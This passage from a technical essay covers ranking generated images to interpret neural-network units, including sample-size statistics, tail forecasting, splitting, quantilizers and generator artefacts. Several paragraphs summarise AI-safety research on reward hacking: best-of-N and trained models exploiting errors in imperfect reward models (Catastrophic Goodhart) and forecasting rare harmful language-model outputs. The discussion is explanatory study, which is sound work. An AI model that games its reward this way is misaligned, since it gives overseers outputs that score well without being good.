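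Real samples are often mixtures of different groups, in which case $N$ can change what the grid shows. Suppose one generated face in 1,000 wears a hat. Bareheaded faces score 0 on average and faces with hats score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A run of 10,000 contains about ten faces with hats. The best of ten normal values averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table from the University of Washington, so the best face with a hat should score about 4.5, against 3.9 for the best bareheaded face. But only about five of the top 25 faces would wear hats, compared with almost all of the top 25 in a run of a million.

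*Sample, Don't Search* explains the general pattern. In a mixture of normal distributions, the group with the heavier tail eventually supplies the maximum as the number of samples, $N$, grows. That group's effective sample size is $N$ times its share of the mixture. Comparing the grid from the first 10,000 samples with the grid from a full, longer run is therefore worthwhile. If they show different things, the description of the unit should include the number of samples.

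### Growth measured on photographs

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, measured how the best activation grows with the number of images. They were interested in the visual cortex, where an experimenter typically has time to show a neuron between 100 and 10,000 images. They used units in CaffeNet, the image classifier from the bell-pepper example, as stand-ins for neurons.

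For about 100 units in each of four layers, they drew random photographs from ImageNet and divided the highest activation by the same unit's highest activation over all 1,431,167 images in their copy of ImageNet. This ratio grew nearly logarithmically with the number of photographs and was still well below 1 at the sample sizes common in neuroscience. The shape of the tail cannot be inferred from this curve, because the expected maximum of normally distributed scores also grows almost logarithmically over that range, by 0.7 standard deviations from 100 to 1,000 samples and 0.6 from 1,000 to 10,000.

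Drawing the photographs from only ten classes gave significantly worse results in the higher layers, probably because ten classes contain too few kinds of object. A researcher who samples a class-conditional generator with only a few labels could have the same problem.

Xiao and Kreiman compared random selection with XDream, their method for evolving images through a generator. XDream starts with 20 random codes, the equivalent of latent vectors, which the generator turns into images. A genetic algorithm then combines the codes of the highest-scoring images and adds random changes to produce 20 new codes. The main experiments ran for 500 generations, or 10,000 images.

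In the example unit, one of CaffeNet's class outputs, the best of the 1,431,167 photographs produced an activation of 40.55, and the evolved image produced 72.42. If the unit's activations were normal with a mean of zero, 40.55 would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean and 72.42 about 8.8, a level random photographs would exceed roughly once in $10^{18}$ draws. If the true tail were close to normal, no plausible number of extra photographs would have reached 72.42, but the tail may be heavier.

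Across seven networks, XDream's images activated the vast majority of units more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did. The images were not always recognisable. The one evolved for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" output had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but did not show a realistic object.

The random draws in these experiments were photographs, not GAN samples, so the results don't show how the best score grows as more generated images are ranked. The mathematics of the maximum is the same, but the best score would grow differently if the generator rarely produced the images that activate a unit most strongly. The score of 72.42 came from evolved codes, which may not resemble random ones, so it doesn't estimate the best score that many random samples from the same generator would reach.

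### The chance of catching a rare feature

If a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of the generator's images, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a feature appears in one image in 10,000, the chance of drawing at least one image with it is 63% with 10,000 samples and 95% with 30,000. For a feature that appears in a fraction $p$ of images, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ samples and a 99% chance about $4.6/p$.

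One example is rarely enough to suggest a pattern. To have a 95% chance of getting at least three examples, you need about $6.3/p$ samples, or 63,000 here. Measuring how common the feature is takes even more. *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) gives the standard figure of 100,000 samples, or $100/p$, for estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within about 10%.

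The fraction $p$ is the feature's frequency in the generator's output, not in the world. If the church generator from the previous section makes fences at a tenth of their real frequency, a researcher needs ten times as many samples to find one. The feature must also raise the activation enough for an image containing it to enter the grid, because nobody looks at the thousands of other images.

When a feature never appears, the same formula gives an upper limit on its frequency. The chance of missing it is $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 10,000 samples without an eyepatch, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 10,000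 of the generator's faces have one. A statistics page from the University of York instead uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the feature and raises the limit to about $3.7/N$.

This conclusion requires checking all 10,000 images, by eye or with a reliable detector. A researcher who has looked only at the top 25 has 25 observations, so if none of them shows an eyepatch, up to 11% of the generator's high-scoring faces could still have one. The rule also works for scores, without anyone having to inspect the images. If no sample out of 10,000 scores above 12, fewer than about three in 10,000 of the generator's images do.

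### Sample sizes in published work

Published sample sizes vary widely because researchers have ranked generated images for different purposes. Shen and colleagues developed InterFaceGAN to find directions in latent space for editing faces. They generated 500,000 faces and used a network trained on CelebA to score each for smile, age, gender, glasses and pose. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a boundary between the two groups.

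They generated so many because a large sample reduces the effect of chance and because faces with glasses were very rare in one of their generators. They used the extremes because their scoring network was unreliable on ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) repeated the procedure on StyleGAN2 with the same numbers. The top 10,000 of 500,000 samples are the top 2%, and if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of them is only about two standard deviations above the average. That is suitable for fitting a boundary, but a grid meant to show what activates a unit should use a smaller share.

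Text-to-image researchers have used much smaller samples to improve the pictures they show. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced the first DALL-E, generated 512 images for each caption and ranked them with a second model that scored how well each image matched the text. *L-Verse* (2021) generated 64 per caption and kept the one with the best CLIP score. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) used 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 averages 2.3, and the best of 512 averages 3.0. Much of the gain therefore comes from the first few images, which helps with making good pictures but not with finding rare features.

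A first run of 10,000 samples is reasonable for studying a unit. It gives a grid of images that score well above average and has a fair chance of including features as rare as one in 10,000. At the speeds in the previous section, a million samples would take nearly five hours with StyleGAN and about 42 hours with Stable Diffusion. The program needs little storage because it can save only each sample's random seed and score, then regenerate the top-scoring samples later. A researcher can extend a run by drawing more samples and merging the two rankings.

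### Predicting scores beyond the sample

If the scores look normally distributed, a small pilot run can give a rough estimate of how high they are likely to go in a longer run. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) estimates the mean and standard deviation from a few samples, then adds to the mean the standard deviation times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, where $N$ is the size of the longer run. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the best of 10,000 samples should score about $2 + 1.5 \times 3.85$, or 7.8. The prediction will be wrong if the upper tail is not normal or if the pilot run gave poor estimates.

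Another approach fits only the highest scores. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to predict dangerous answers that a language model might give after release but not during testing. For each test query, they measured the probability $p$ of a harmful output and converted it to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities. They then assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction above a score $s$ falls in a straight line:

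$$\ln \Pr[\text{score} > s] \approx \alpha s + \beta.$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest scores. If $Q(N)$ is the score that one query in $N$ exceeds, the line gives

$$Q(N) = -\frac{\ln N + \beta}{\alpha}.$$

The same calculation works for activations. Suppose one generated image in 1,000 scores above 9 and the slope $\alpha$ is −2. The threshold for an event 1,000 times rarer is higher by $\ln(1000)/2$, about 3.5, so one image in a million should score above 12.5.

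Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 when they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The normal fit was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Most samples are ordinary, so a fit to all of them can describe the extremes poorly.

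*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, but for an easier task. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst case in the other 70%, which is only 2.3 times as many queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the ways a straight-line forecast can go wrong. One is noise. A line through ten points is uncertain however many samples lie below them, and it tends to be too steep, which makes the forecast too high. Another is a curved tail. The one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores of a normal distribution are 2.33 and 3.09, and a straight line through them predicts 5.4 for one in a million, but the true value is 4.75. When the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low instead.

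The most serious failure occurs when the sample lacks a rare kind of input. In the earlier example with hats, a pilot run of 1,000 faces has a 37% chance of containing no hats. The line would then describe only bareheaded faces, and a close fit to the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can also fail badly on real data. When they scored toxic prompts from real users by the probability that a language model's reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested.

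One proposal is to retrain the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. That may suit a company preparing to release a model, but for a researcher who wants to know what a unit has learned, retraining would change the thing under study. For a ranking, it is better to use the forecast to help decide whether more sampling is worthwhile and then draw the samples, because the researcher needs the images and a forecast gives only a number.

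### Reaching rarer images by splitting

Multilevel splitting finds rare high scorers without drawing all the ordinary images that plain sampling would need. It reaches a one-in-a-million event through a series of levels, with one in ten samples from each level reaching the next. The method dates from the 1950s, when physicists used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of long molecules, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

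With a generator, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 latent vectors, score their images and keep the 100 highest. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy slightly, many times over, and reject any change that takes its score below the level.
4. Keep the 100 highest scorers, raise the level to the lowest of their scores, and return to step 2.

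For a latent vector $z$ with a normal prior, a suitable small change is

$$z' = \sqrt{1-b^2}\, z + b\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh random vector from the prior and $b$ is a small number between 0 and 1. The square root keeps the changed vectors from drifting away from the prior. With enough changes, the images therefore approach random draws from the generator's output above the level, just as in an ordinary ranking. No step needs a gradient.

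The probability of reaching the final level $L_K$ is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps,

$$\Pr[a \ge L_K] = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \Pr[a \ge L_j \mid a \ge L_{j-1}],$$

where $L_0$ is low enough to include every image. Six selections of one in ten reach a level that about one image in a million exceeds. With 20 changes per copy in each round, the run generates about 101,000 images and ends with 100 at that level. Plain sampling would need about 100 million images to find as many, although its 100 would be independent of one another.

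*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting to look for rare failures in neural networks. One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties it should satisfy. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed eight of these, while splitting found a failure for all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

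Those runs used 10,000 samples and made 1,000 changes to each at every level, or ten million evaluations per level. That takes little compute for a tiny network, but generating ten million StyleGAN faces would take nearly two days. Webb and colleagues needed many changes per sample because they wanted accurate probabilities, and they found that the number of changes mattered more for rarer events and larger inputs. A researcher who only wants to see high-scoring images could try far fewer changes, but many of the results might be near-copies.

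Near-copies can mislead someone looking for patterns. If most of the final images descend from one face in the first round, they may share its beard or background for reasons unrelated to the unit. Splitting can also lose a whole kind of image early on. If the first 1,000 faces include no hats, small changes to them may never produce one, even if hats would have scored highest. Recording which original sample each image came from reveals the first problem, and repeating the run with several new sets of starting samples helps with both.

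## When the selected images can be trusted to be realistic

Longer runs produce rarer images, and some of those are generator failures, such as a face with a distorted mouth. How many failures appear in the grid depends on how common they are, how small a fraction of images the ranking keeps, and how the unit scores them. The first two factors alone guarantee a limit on that number, but the limit is often too weak to be useful.

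### An upper limit on unrealistic images

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that one output of the generator is unrealistic, by whatever definition the researcher chooses. Best-of-$N$ can return an unrealistic image only if the run contains at least one. The chance of that is at most the sum of the $N$ separate chances, so

$$\Pr[\text{best-of-}N \text{ is unrealistic}] \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N \le N\varepsilon.$$

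For a grid, the argument is a matter of counting. A run contains $N\varepsilon$ unrealistic images on average, and its top $k$ can't contain more than the whole run does. With $q = k/N$ for the fraction kept,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{unrealistic share of the top } k] \le \frac{N\varepsilon}{k} = \frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

Neither argument depends on which unit is being studied, so both limits hold even for a unit that responds most strongly to distorted faces. With 10,000 samples and a grid of 25, ranking can multiply the expected share of unrealistic images by at most 400. If one output in a million is unrealistic, the top image is unrealistic at most 1% of the time, and the expected share in the grid is at most 0.04%.

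These are averages over repeated runs. A researcher who ranks the same 10,000 images for 1,000 units gets the same guarantee for each unit, but failures will tend to affect many units at once, because one distorted face could appear in hundreds of grids. The researcher can check whether this has happened by drawing new samples for the units that look most interesting.

### How far selection moves from the generator

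The same facts limit how much the selected images can differ from the generator's ordinary output. This difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected images, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each image's probability. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

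For each image, let $u$ be the share of the generator's output that scores lower. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ such values has density $N u^{N-1}$, so best-of-$N$ makes an image $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as the generator does. This factor is never more than $N$. The average of $\log u$ for the highest of $N$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is

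$$\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For 10,000 samples the divergence is 9.2 − 1.0, or about 8.2 nats. It grows slowly with the number of samples, and reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which uses the formula to study language models. A random draw from the top fraction $q$ has a divergence of $-\log q$, which is 6.0 nats for the top 25 of 10,000.

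The best-of-$N$ formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however large $N$ is. They also showed that the formula is nearly exact when a run is unlikely to produce the same output twice. This is normally the case for a generator that starts from 512 continuous random numbers, provided the scores don't tie.

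The divergence in the other direction is far larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of $N - 1 - \log N$, or about 9,990 nats for 10,000 samples. The divergence is so large because best-of-$N$ almost never returns the low-scoring images that make up much of the generator's output. The generator can therefore produce the top images, but they are very unrepresentative of what it usually makes.

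A small divergence is also a much weaker guarantee than the limit of $N\varepsilon$. If one output in a million is unrealistic, best-of-10,000 returns one at most 1% of the time. But another method that stayed within 8.2 nats of the generator could return unrealistic images 64% of the time, because the divergence is an average and doesn't stop a few images from becoming hundreds of thousands of times more likely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a stronger result for language models trained on an imperfect reward. If extreme rewards are common enough, a model can reach any average reward with almost no divergence from the original model, while its answers get no better.

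### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers arrived at the same limit of $\varepsilon/q$ while trying to design a system that pursues a goal without taking extreme actions that its designers forgot to rule out. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer. A quantilizer picks a random action from the top fraction $q$ of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, instead of taking the action with the highest expected utility.

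Taylor showed that a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% has an expected harm of at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, and one choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. This counts only harm that the utility function leaves out. If an unrealistic image has a harm of 1 and every other image a harm of 0, the bound is $\varepsilon/q$. Picking one image at random from the grid therefore closely approximates quantilizing, with the generator as the trusted distribution and the activation as the utility. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-$N$ as a simpler method that is almost as good.

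Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. A method that has to be safe for every possible cost function can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, since the whole cost might fall on that action. The best method under that limit makes the top-scoring actions $1/q$ times as likely and drops the rest. So once a researcher has decided how much risk of unrealistic images to accept, keeping only the top fraction $q$ of the ranked images gives the highest average activation.

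*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee covers only hidden losses. If an action can also have unlimited hidden benefits, a quantilizer may lose them, and only copying the trusted distribution is safe. This problem doesn't arise for realism, because the worst possible outcome is a grid with no realistic images. But MIRI also stresses that the guarantee depends entirely on the choice of trusted distribution, and a generator may not deserve much trust.

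### When the limit is empty

A limit above 100% rules nothing out, and $\varepsilon/q$ exceeds 100% whenever unrealistic images are more common than the fraction kept. For a grid of 25 from 10,000, that happens once more than one output in 400 is unrealistic. The actual share of unrealistic images among those scoring above a cutoff $t$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon \, \Pr[\text{score} > t \mid \text{unrealistic}]}{\Pr[\text{score} > t]},$$

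so it depends on how often each kind of image gets a high score.

Suppose 1% of a generator's faces contain artefacts. The scores of the clean faces are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the faces with artefacts have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

| Fraction kept | Upper limit $\varepsilon/q$ | Actual share of artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 10% | 2.6% |
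| Top 1 in 100 | 100% | 12% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | none | 50% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | none | 98% |

The cutoff for the top 1 in 1,000 is a score of about 3.3. Only about one clean face in 2,000 scores that high, compared with one artefact in 20, because the cutoff is just 1.6 of the artefacts' own standard deviations above their mean. Artefacts are 99 times rarer than clean faces but about 100 times as likely to score above the cutoff, so they make up about half of the faces above it. In the top 25 of 10,000, about seven faces would be artefacts, and the highest-scoring face would be an artefact about nine times in ten. In the top 25 of a million, nearly all would be artefacts.

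Comparing average scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two groups have the same average. If they also had the same distribution of scores, artefacts would still make up 1% of the images kept, however small the fraction.

A longer run therefore isn't always better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for choosing a language model's answers with an imperfect reward model. Best-of-$N$ with the right $N$ can work as well as any method under strict conditions on the original model, but when $N$ is too large, it selects answers that score well because of errors in the reward.

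One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested avoiding the extreme top, for instance by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of above the 90th. The guarantee is the same, since both bands contain a tenth of the distribution. In the example with faces, dropping the top 1 in 1,000 from the top 1 in 100 would reduce the share of artefacts from 12% to about 7.5%. That is a modest improvement, and it discards the faces with the highest activations.

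Kwa and colleagues also studied selection above a cutoff, modeling each score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a light enough tail, quality keeps rising as the cutoff rises, but if the tail is sufficiently heavy, the selected items eventually have only average quality because nearly all the high scores come from error. In a ranking of images, "quality" would be how strongly an image shows the feature that the unit responds to on real photographs.

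Kwa and colleagues checked two language reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but it was unclear whether its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were heavy-tailed. A unit's responses might likewise have a light tail on clean images and a heavier one on artefacts. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality, which their theorems about cutoffs assume.

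### Four assumptions behind a realistic grid

The guarantee holds only if the generator makes few unrealistic images, which is hard to establish. Liang and colleagues write that a large proportion of the images from random latent vectors have visible flaws. Even a very simple GAN can fail often. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* describes one trained to produce points in 25 small clusters on a plane. Only 70% of its points landed close to a cluster.

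A researcher can estimate $\varepsilon$ by inspecting random outputs. By the $3/N$ rule from the previous section, a researcher who finds no flaws in 300 images can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of outputs are flawed. But 1% of 10,000 samples is 100 images, more than enough to fill a grid of 25. Limiting the grid to one unrealistic face on average would require a rate of one in 10,000, and confirming that rate would take about 30,000 images with no flaws. For visible flaws, it is much easier to look at the 25 faces in the grid. The guarantee would be more valuable for flaws that people can't see, but they can't estimate $\varepsilon$ for those flaws by inspection.

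If $\varepsilon$ isn't small enough, the grid can still be realistic, provided unrealistic images are no more likely than clean ones to pass the cutoff. Their expected share of the grid is then at most $\varepsilon$ at any depth, so with a generator that produces 1% artefacts, a grid of 25 would contain at least one artefact less than a quarter of the time. If unrealistic images are more likely to pass, artefacts can dominate the grid, as in the table. The assumption may hold for one unit and fail for another. For example, a unit that responds to smooth skin might give its highest scores to faces that the generator has made unnaturally smooth.

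A grid of realistic images can still misrepresent which real photographs the unit responds to if the generator fails to produce some kinds of real photographs. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals, 2019) compared its generator with BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN with more layers, set to produce its most varied samples. BigGAN-deep's samples of the tench, a freshwater fish, included no views from above, and its samples of ostriches included no close-ups.

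*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) proposed detecting such gaps by training a classifier only on generated images and then measuring its accuracy on real ones. Razavi and colleagues report 73% accuracy for a classifier trained on real ImageNet photographs, 55% for one trained on images from their own generator, VQ-VAE-2, and 43% for one trained on images from BigGAN-deep.

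Low accuracy on this test could also mean that the images are unrealistic. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) therefore pairs it with the reverse test, in which a classifier trained on real images classifies generated ones. A generator that makes only perfect, typical images of ostriches would score high on the reverse test but low on the original one.

The remaining assumption is that the classifier responds the same way to generated and real images with the same content. Razavi and colleagues found evidence against this with Inception, a widely used ImageNet classifier. Their system compresses and reconstructs images, which blurs them slightly. Doing this to real photographs raised the FID, which compares two sets of images by Inception's internal values, from about 2 to about 10, although the content hadn't changed.

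They also found that the classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images reached 54.8% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but 58.7% on the same photographs after compression and reconstruction. If a studied unit is this sensitive to how an image was made, faces with more of the generator's typical blur or texture may rank above others with equally clear glasses. Those faces could look entirely realistic to a person.

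### The length of a latent vector

Because of this guarantee, ranking also avoids a problem that affects searches through latent space. A latent vector drawn from the usual prior has $D$ independent standard normal entries. The square of each entry averages 1, so the squared length averages $D$. The variations mostly cancel, so the length is nearly always close to $\sqrt{D}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 when $D$ is large. For StyleGAN, where $D = 512$, the typical length is 22.6.

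The density is nevertheless highest at the centre of the distribution, where in 512 dimensions it is about $10^{111}$ times as high as at a typical sample. Random vectors never land near the centre because the region around it has almost no volume compared with the shell at length 22.6. The generator was therefore not trained on vectors from the centre. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a diffusion model failed to produce a proper image from the central point.

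*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) showed a milder version of the problem. Random vectors of 100 numbers have a length of about 10, but the midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the typical length. Images generated from the middle of such lines were visibly weaker. Following an arc that kept the length near 10 avoided this.

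Ranking almost never selects a latent vector whose length is far from typical. Vectors whose length differs from 22.6 by more than 4 are so rare that the top-ranked of 10,000 samples will be one of them less than one time in 1,000, whatever the unit responds to. The difference is usually much smaller. If a unit's activation rises steadily along one direction in latent space, for example, the best of 10,000 samples will have a coordinate of about 3.85 in that direction. Its other 511 coordinates will still be ordinary random numbers, so its length will be about 22.9.

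An optimiser following the gradient won't necessarily stop at 3.85. If it moves the latent vector 30 units in the same direction, the vector's length rises to about 38. Recent StyleGAN code prevents this increase by rescaling every latent vector to the same length, as Liang and colleagues point out. But the optimiser can still turn the vector until its full length of 22.6 units lies along that direction, while random vectors rarely extend more than 4 units along it.

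A vector of normal length therefore doesn't always produce a realistic image. Bodin and colleagues tested vectors whose entries were all equal and whose length was the most likely one for a random vector. Neither Stable Diffusion nor Stable Diffusion 3 could turn such a vector into a realistic image. Random vectors rescaled to exactly the same length did produce realistic images. The models apparently rely on other properties of random vectors, such as varied entries.

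Several methods for optimising the starting noise of a diffusion model try to preserve the properties of random noise. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) adds a penalty for improbable noise, averaged over random rearrangements of the noise vector's entries. *ORIGEN* (2025) warns that penalising only the vector's length doesn't directly prevent large departures from the original distribution, and that the search can get stuck at a mediocre score. *NoiseTilt* (2026) notes that such penalties encourage particular properties of random noise but can't guarantee them.

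*MIRA* (2025) reports that noise can stay close to its starting point and still produce very different images, and that plain maximisation often leads to oversaturated, high-contrast pictures. Ranking doesn't have this problem. Every set of images corresponds to a set of latent vectors, so if best-of-$N$ makes no set of vectors more than $N$ times as likely, it makes no set of images more than $N$ times as likely either. But this only keeps the selected images close to the generator's output, and random vectors of typical length produce many of the flawed images that Liang and colleagues describe.

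### Filtering with a discriminator

If too many outputs are unrealistic, a researcher can try to remove them before ranking. A GAN comes with a network trained for a similar purpose, the discriminator. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues developed discriminator rejection sampling to use it after training. In theory, a perfectly trained discriminator would output

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

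where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of real and generated images. It follows that $D/(1-D)$ is how many times more common an image ought to be. An output of 0.8 means four times as common, and 0.2 means a quarter as common. If 4 is the highest ratio for any image, the method always keeps images of the first kind and keeps one in 16 of the second. The accepted images would then follow the real distribution exactly.

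Rejection sampling makes images that the generator produces too often less common relative to the rest, whereas a simple cutoff, such as discarding everything with $D$ below 0.5, would remove them all. For example, if a generator made plain front-facing portraits twice as often as it should, their $D$ would be one third, and the cutoff would discard every one.

In practice, the exact result cannot be achieved. The discriminator learns from a limited set of photographs and never becomes perfect, and the real and generated distributions may barely overlap. The highest ratio is also unknown, so Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 samples. With that estimate, 98.9% of the samples had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted. They therefore adjusted the method to accept many more images, but the accepted images no longer follow the real distribution exactly.

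In the test with 25 clusters, the adjusted method still raised the share of good points from 70% to 90%, and the GAN covered as many clusters as before. Azadi and colleagues also applied it on ImageNet to an improved version of SAGAN, a leading GAN at the time. The FID, for which lower is better, fell from 14.8 to about 13.6. The Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier can confidently assign to a class, rose from 62 to 76. Some images that the classifier couldn't recognise still had a high chance of being accepted, which they attribute to the imperfect discriminator.

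This kind of filter needs a discriminator whose outputs are accurate probabilities. *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which describes a related method, points out that a discriminator can rank images correctly and still give the wrong ratios. If half of the images with an output of 0.8 are generated, the filter will keep too many of them. Held-out real and generated images can be used to correct the discriminator's outputs.

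Filtering could improve a ranking considerably. In the example with 1% artefacts, a filter that removed nine artefacts in ten and no clean faces would reduce the expected number of artefacts in the grid from about seven to about one. The researcher can work down the ranked list, filtering each image until 25 have passed. This gives the same result as filtering every sample first, with far fewer calls to the discriminator.

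The calculation assumes that the filter removes artefacts regardless of their scores. The generator was trained against this discriminator, or an earlier state of it, so the remaining artefacts are likely to be ones the discriminator doesn't detect. If those artefacts also strongly activate the unit, filtering will do little. Filtering also can't add kinds of image that the generator doesn't produce, and it may remove unusual but realistic images, such as those of rare hats.

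### Filtering with a classifier

Razavi and colleagues used a classifier to filter out unrealistic samples. Their generator, VQ-VAE-2, produces a compressed code for an image of a requested class and then decodes it. Its training objective penalises it heavily for leaving out any of the training images, so it makes varied images but also some poor ones. They scored each sample by the probability that an ImageNet classifier assigned to the requested class and rejected those with low scores, reasoning that realistic images are easier to classify correctly.

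Rejecting samples in this way lowered the FID from roughly 30 to roughly 10. It also gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than truncation did when applied to BigGAN-deep. It still reduces variety, because the filter discards any image that is hard for the classifier to recognize, including realistic ones. For example, it could discard a realistic but unusual image of a lemon along with the distorted ones.

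This filter also ranks images by a class score, so its success is some evidence that high class scores go with realism, at least when the selection is mild. It doesn't show that the pattern continues in the top 25 of 10,000 images, or that it holds for internal units. The measurement is also partly circular, because FID is computed with Inception, which was trained on ImageNet too. Selecting images that score highly on one ImageNet classifier may improve the FID for reasons unrelated to realism.

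Filtering images with a classifier can also make it harder to tell what a unit responds to. If the filter is the network under study, its preferences affect both which images are kept and how they are ranked. Using a different network may not help, because it may have learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. For example, if the filter recognises sheep partly by grass, it will remove sheep on bare rock, and the top 25 will show grass whether or not the unit responds to it. The random grid for comparison should therefore come from the filtered images, so that grass is equally common in both grids unless the unit favours it.

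## How generator artefacts come to look like learned features

Suppose 15 of the 25 top-ranked faces have a small shiny blob beside the jaw. The blob could be a *generator artefact*, a property of the images that comes from the generator and not from its training photographs. A researcher might instead conclude that the unit detects earrings.

Generator artefacts can look like learned features for several reasons. An artefact may activate the unit directly. The generator may also link two attributes. For example, if it tends to put glasses on older faces, a unit that responds to older faces may seem to respond to glasses. If the generator can't produce what the unit responds to, the top-ranked samples show the closest match it can produce. And if all the generator's images are more typical than real photographs, the researcher may mistake that sameness for the unit's preference.

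### Visible flaws

The first StyleGAN produced droplet-shaped blobs, which StyleGAN2 drastically reduced, as Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) recount in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*. Other generators leave a repeated checkerboard texture, a well-known flaw that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They enlarge an image by adding together small patches that overlap unevenly, so some pixels are covered by more patches than their neighbours, in a regular pattern. *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) lists odd colours and a lack of symmetry as other artefacts. Backgrounds can also contain part of an extra face.

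A unit can respond to such flaws because its training never penalised it for doing so. A classifier trained on photographs may have learned to detect earrings by looking for small bright highlights beside the jaw, since little else in photographs looks like that. A droplet artefact in the same place then also produces a high activation. The unit does respond to droplet artefacts, but this doesn't matter for photographs because they don't contain any.

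Flawed samples can also cluster at one end of a ranking. In 2019 a website called Judge Fake People let the public vote on the attractiveness of about 2,000 StyleGAN faces, not their realism. According to PetaPixel's *This Site Ranks the Attractiveness of AI-Generated Faces*, many of the lowest-ranked faces were badly distorted by glitches, while most of the highest-ranked looked like photographs.

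"Attractive" is one of the 40 attributes in CelebA. If a classifier's output for it resembled the public's votes, the 25 generated faces with the highest scores would look clean. The 25 with the lowest scores might mostly have glitches, and so might the top 25 for an internal unit that responds to unattractive faces. A researcher could then report that the classifier has learned to give asymmetrical faces lower scores, even though no real face in its training data was distorted in that way.

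### Traces in the frequencies

People can't see every artefact. Any image can be written as a sum of regular wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). In photographs, these patterns get steadily weaker as the frequency rises, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

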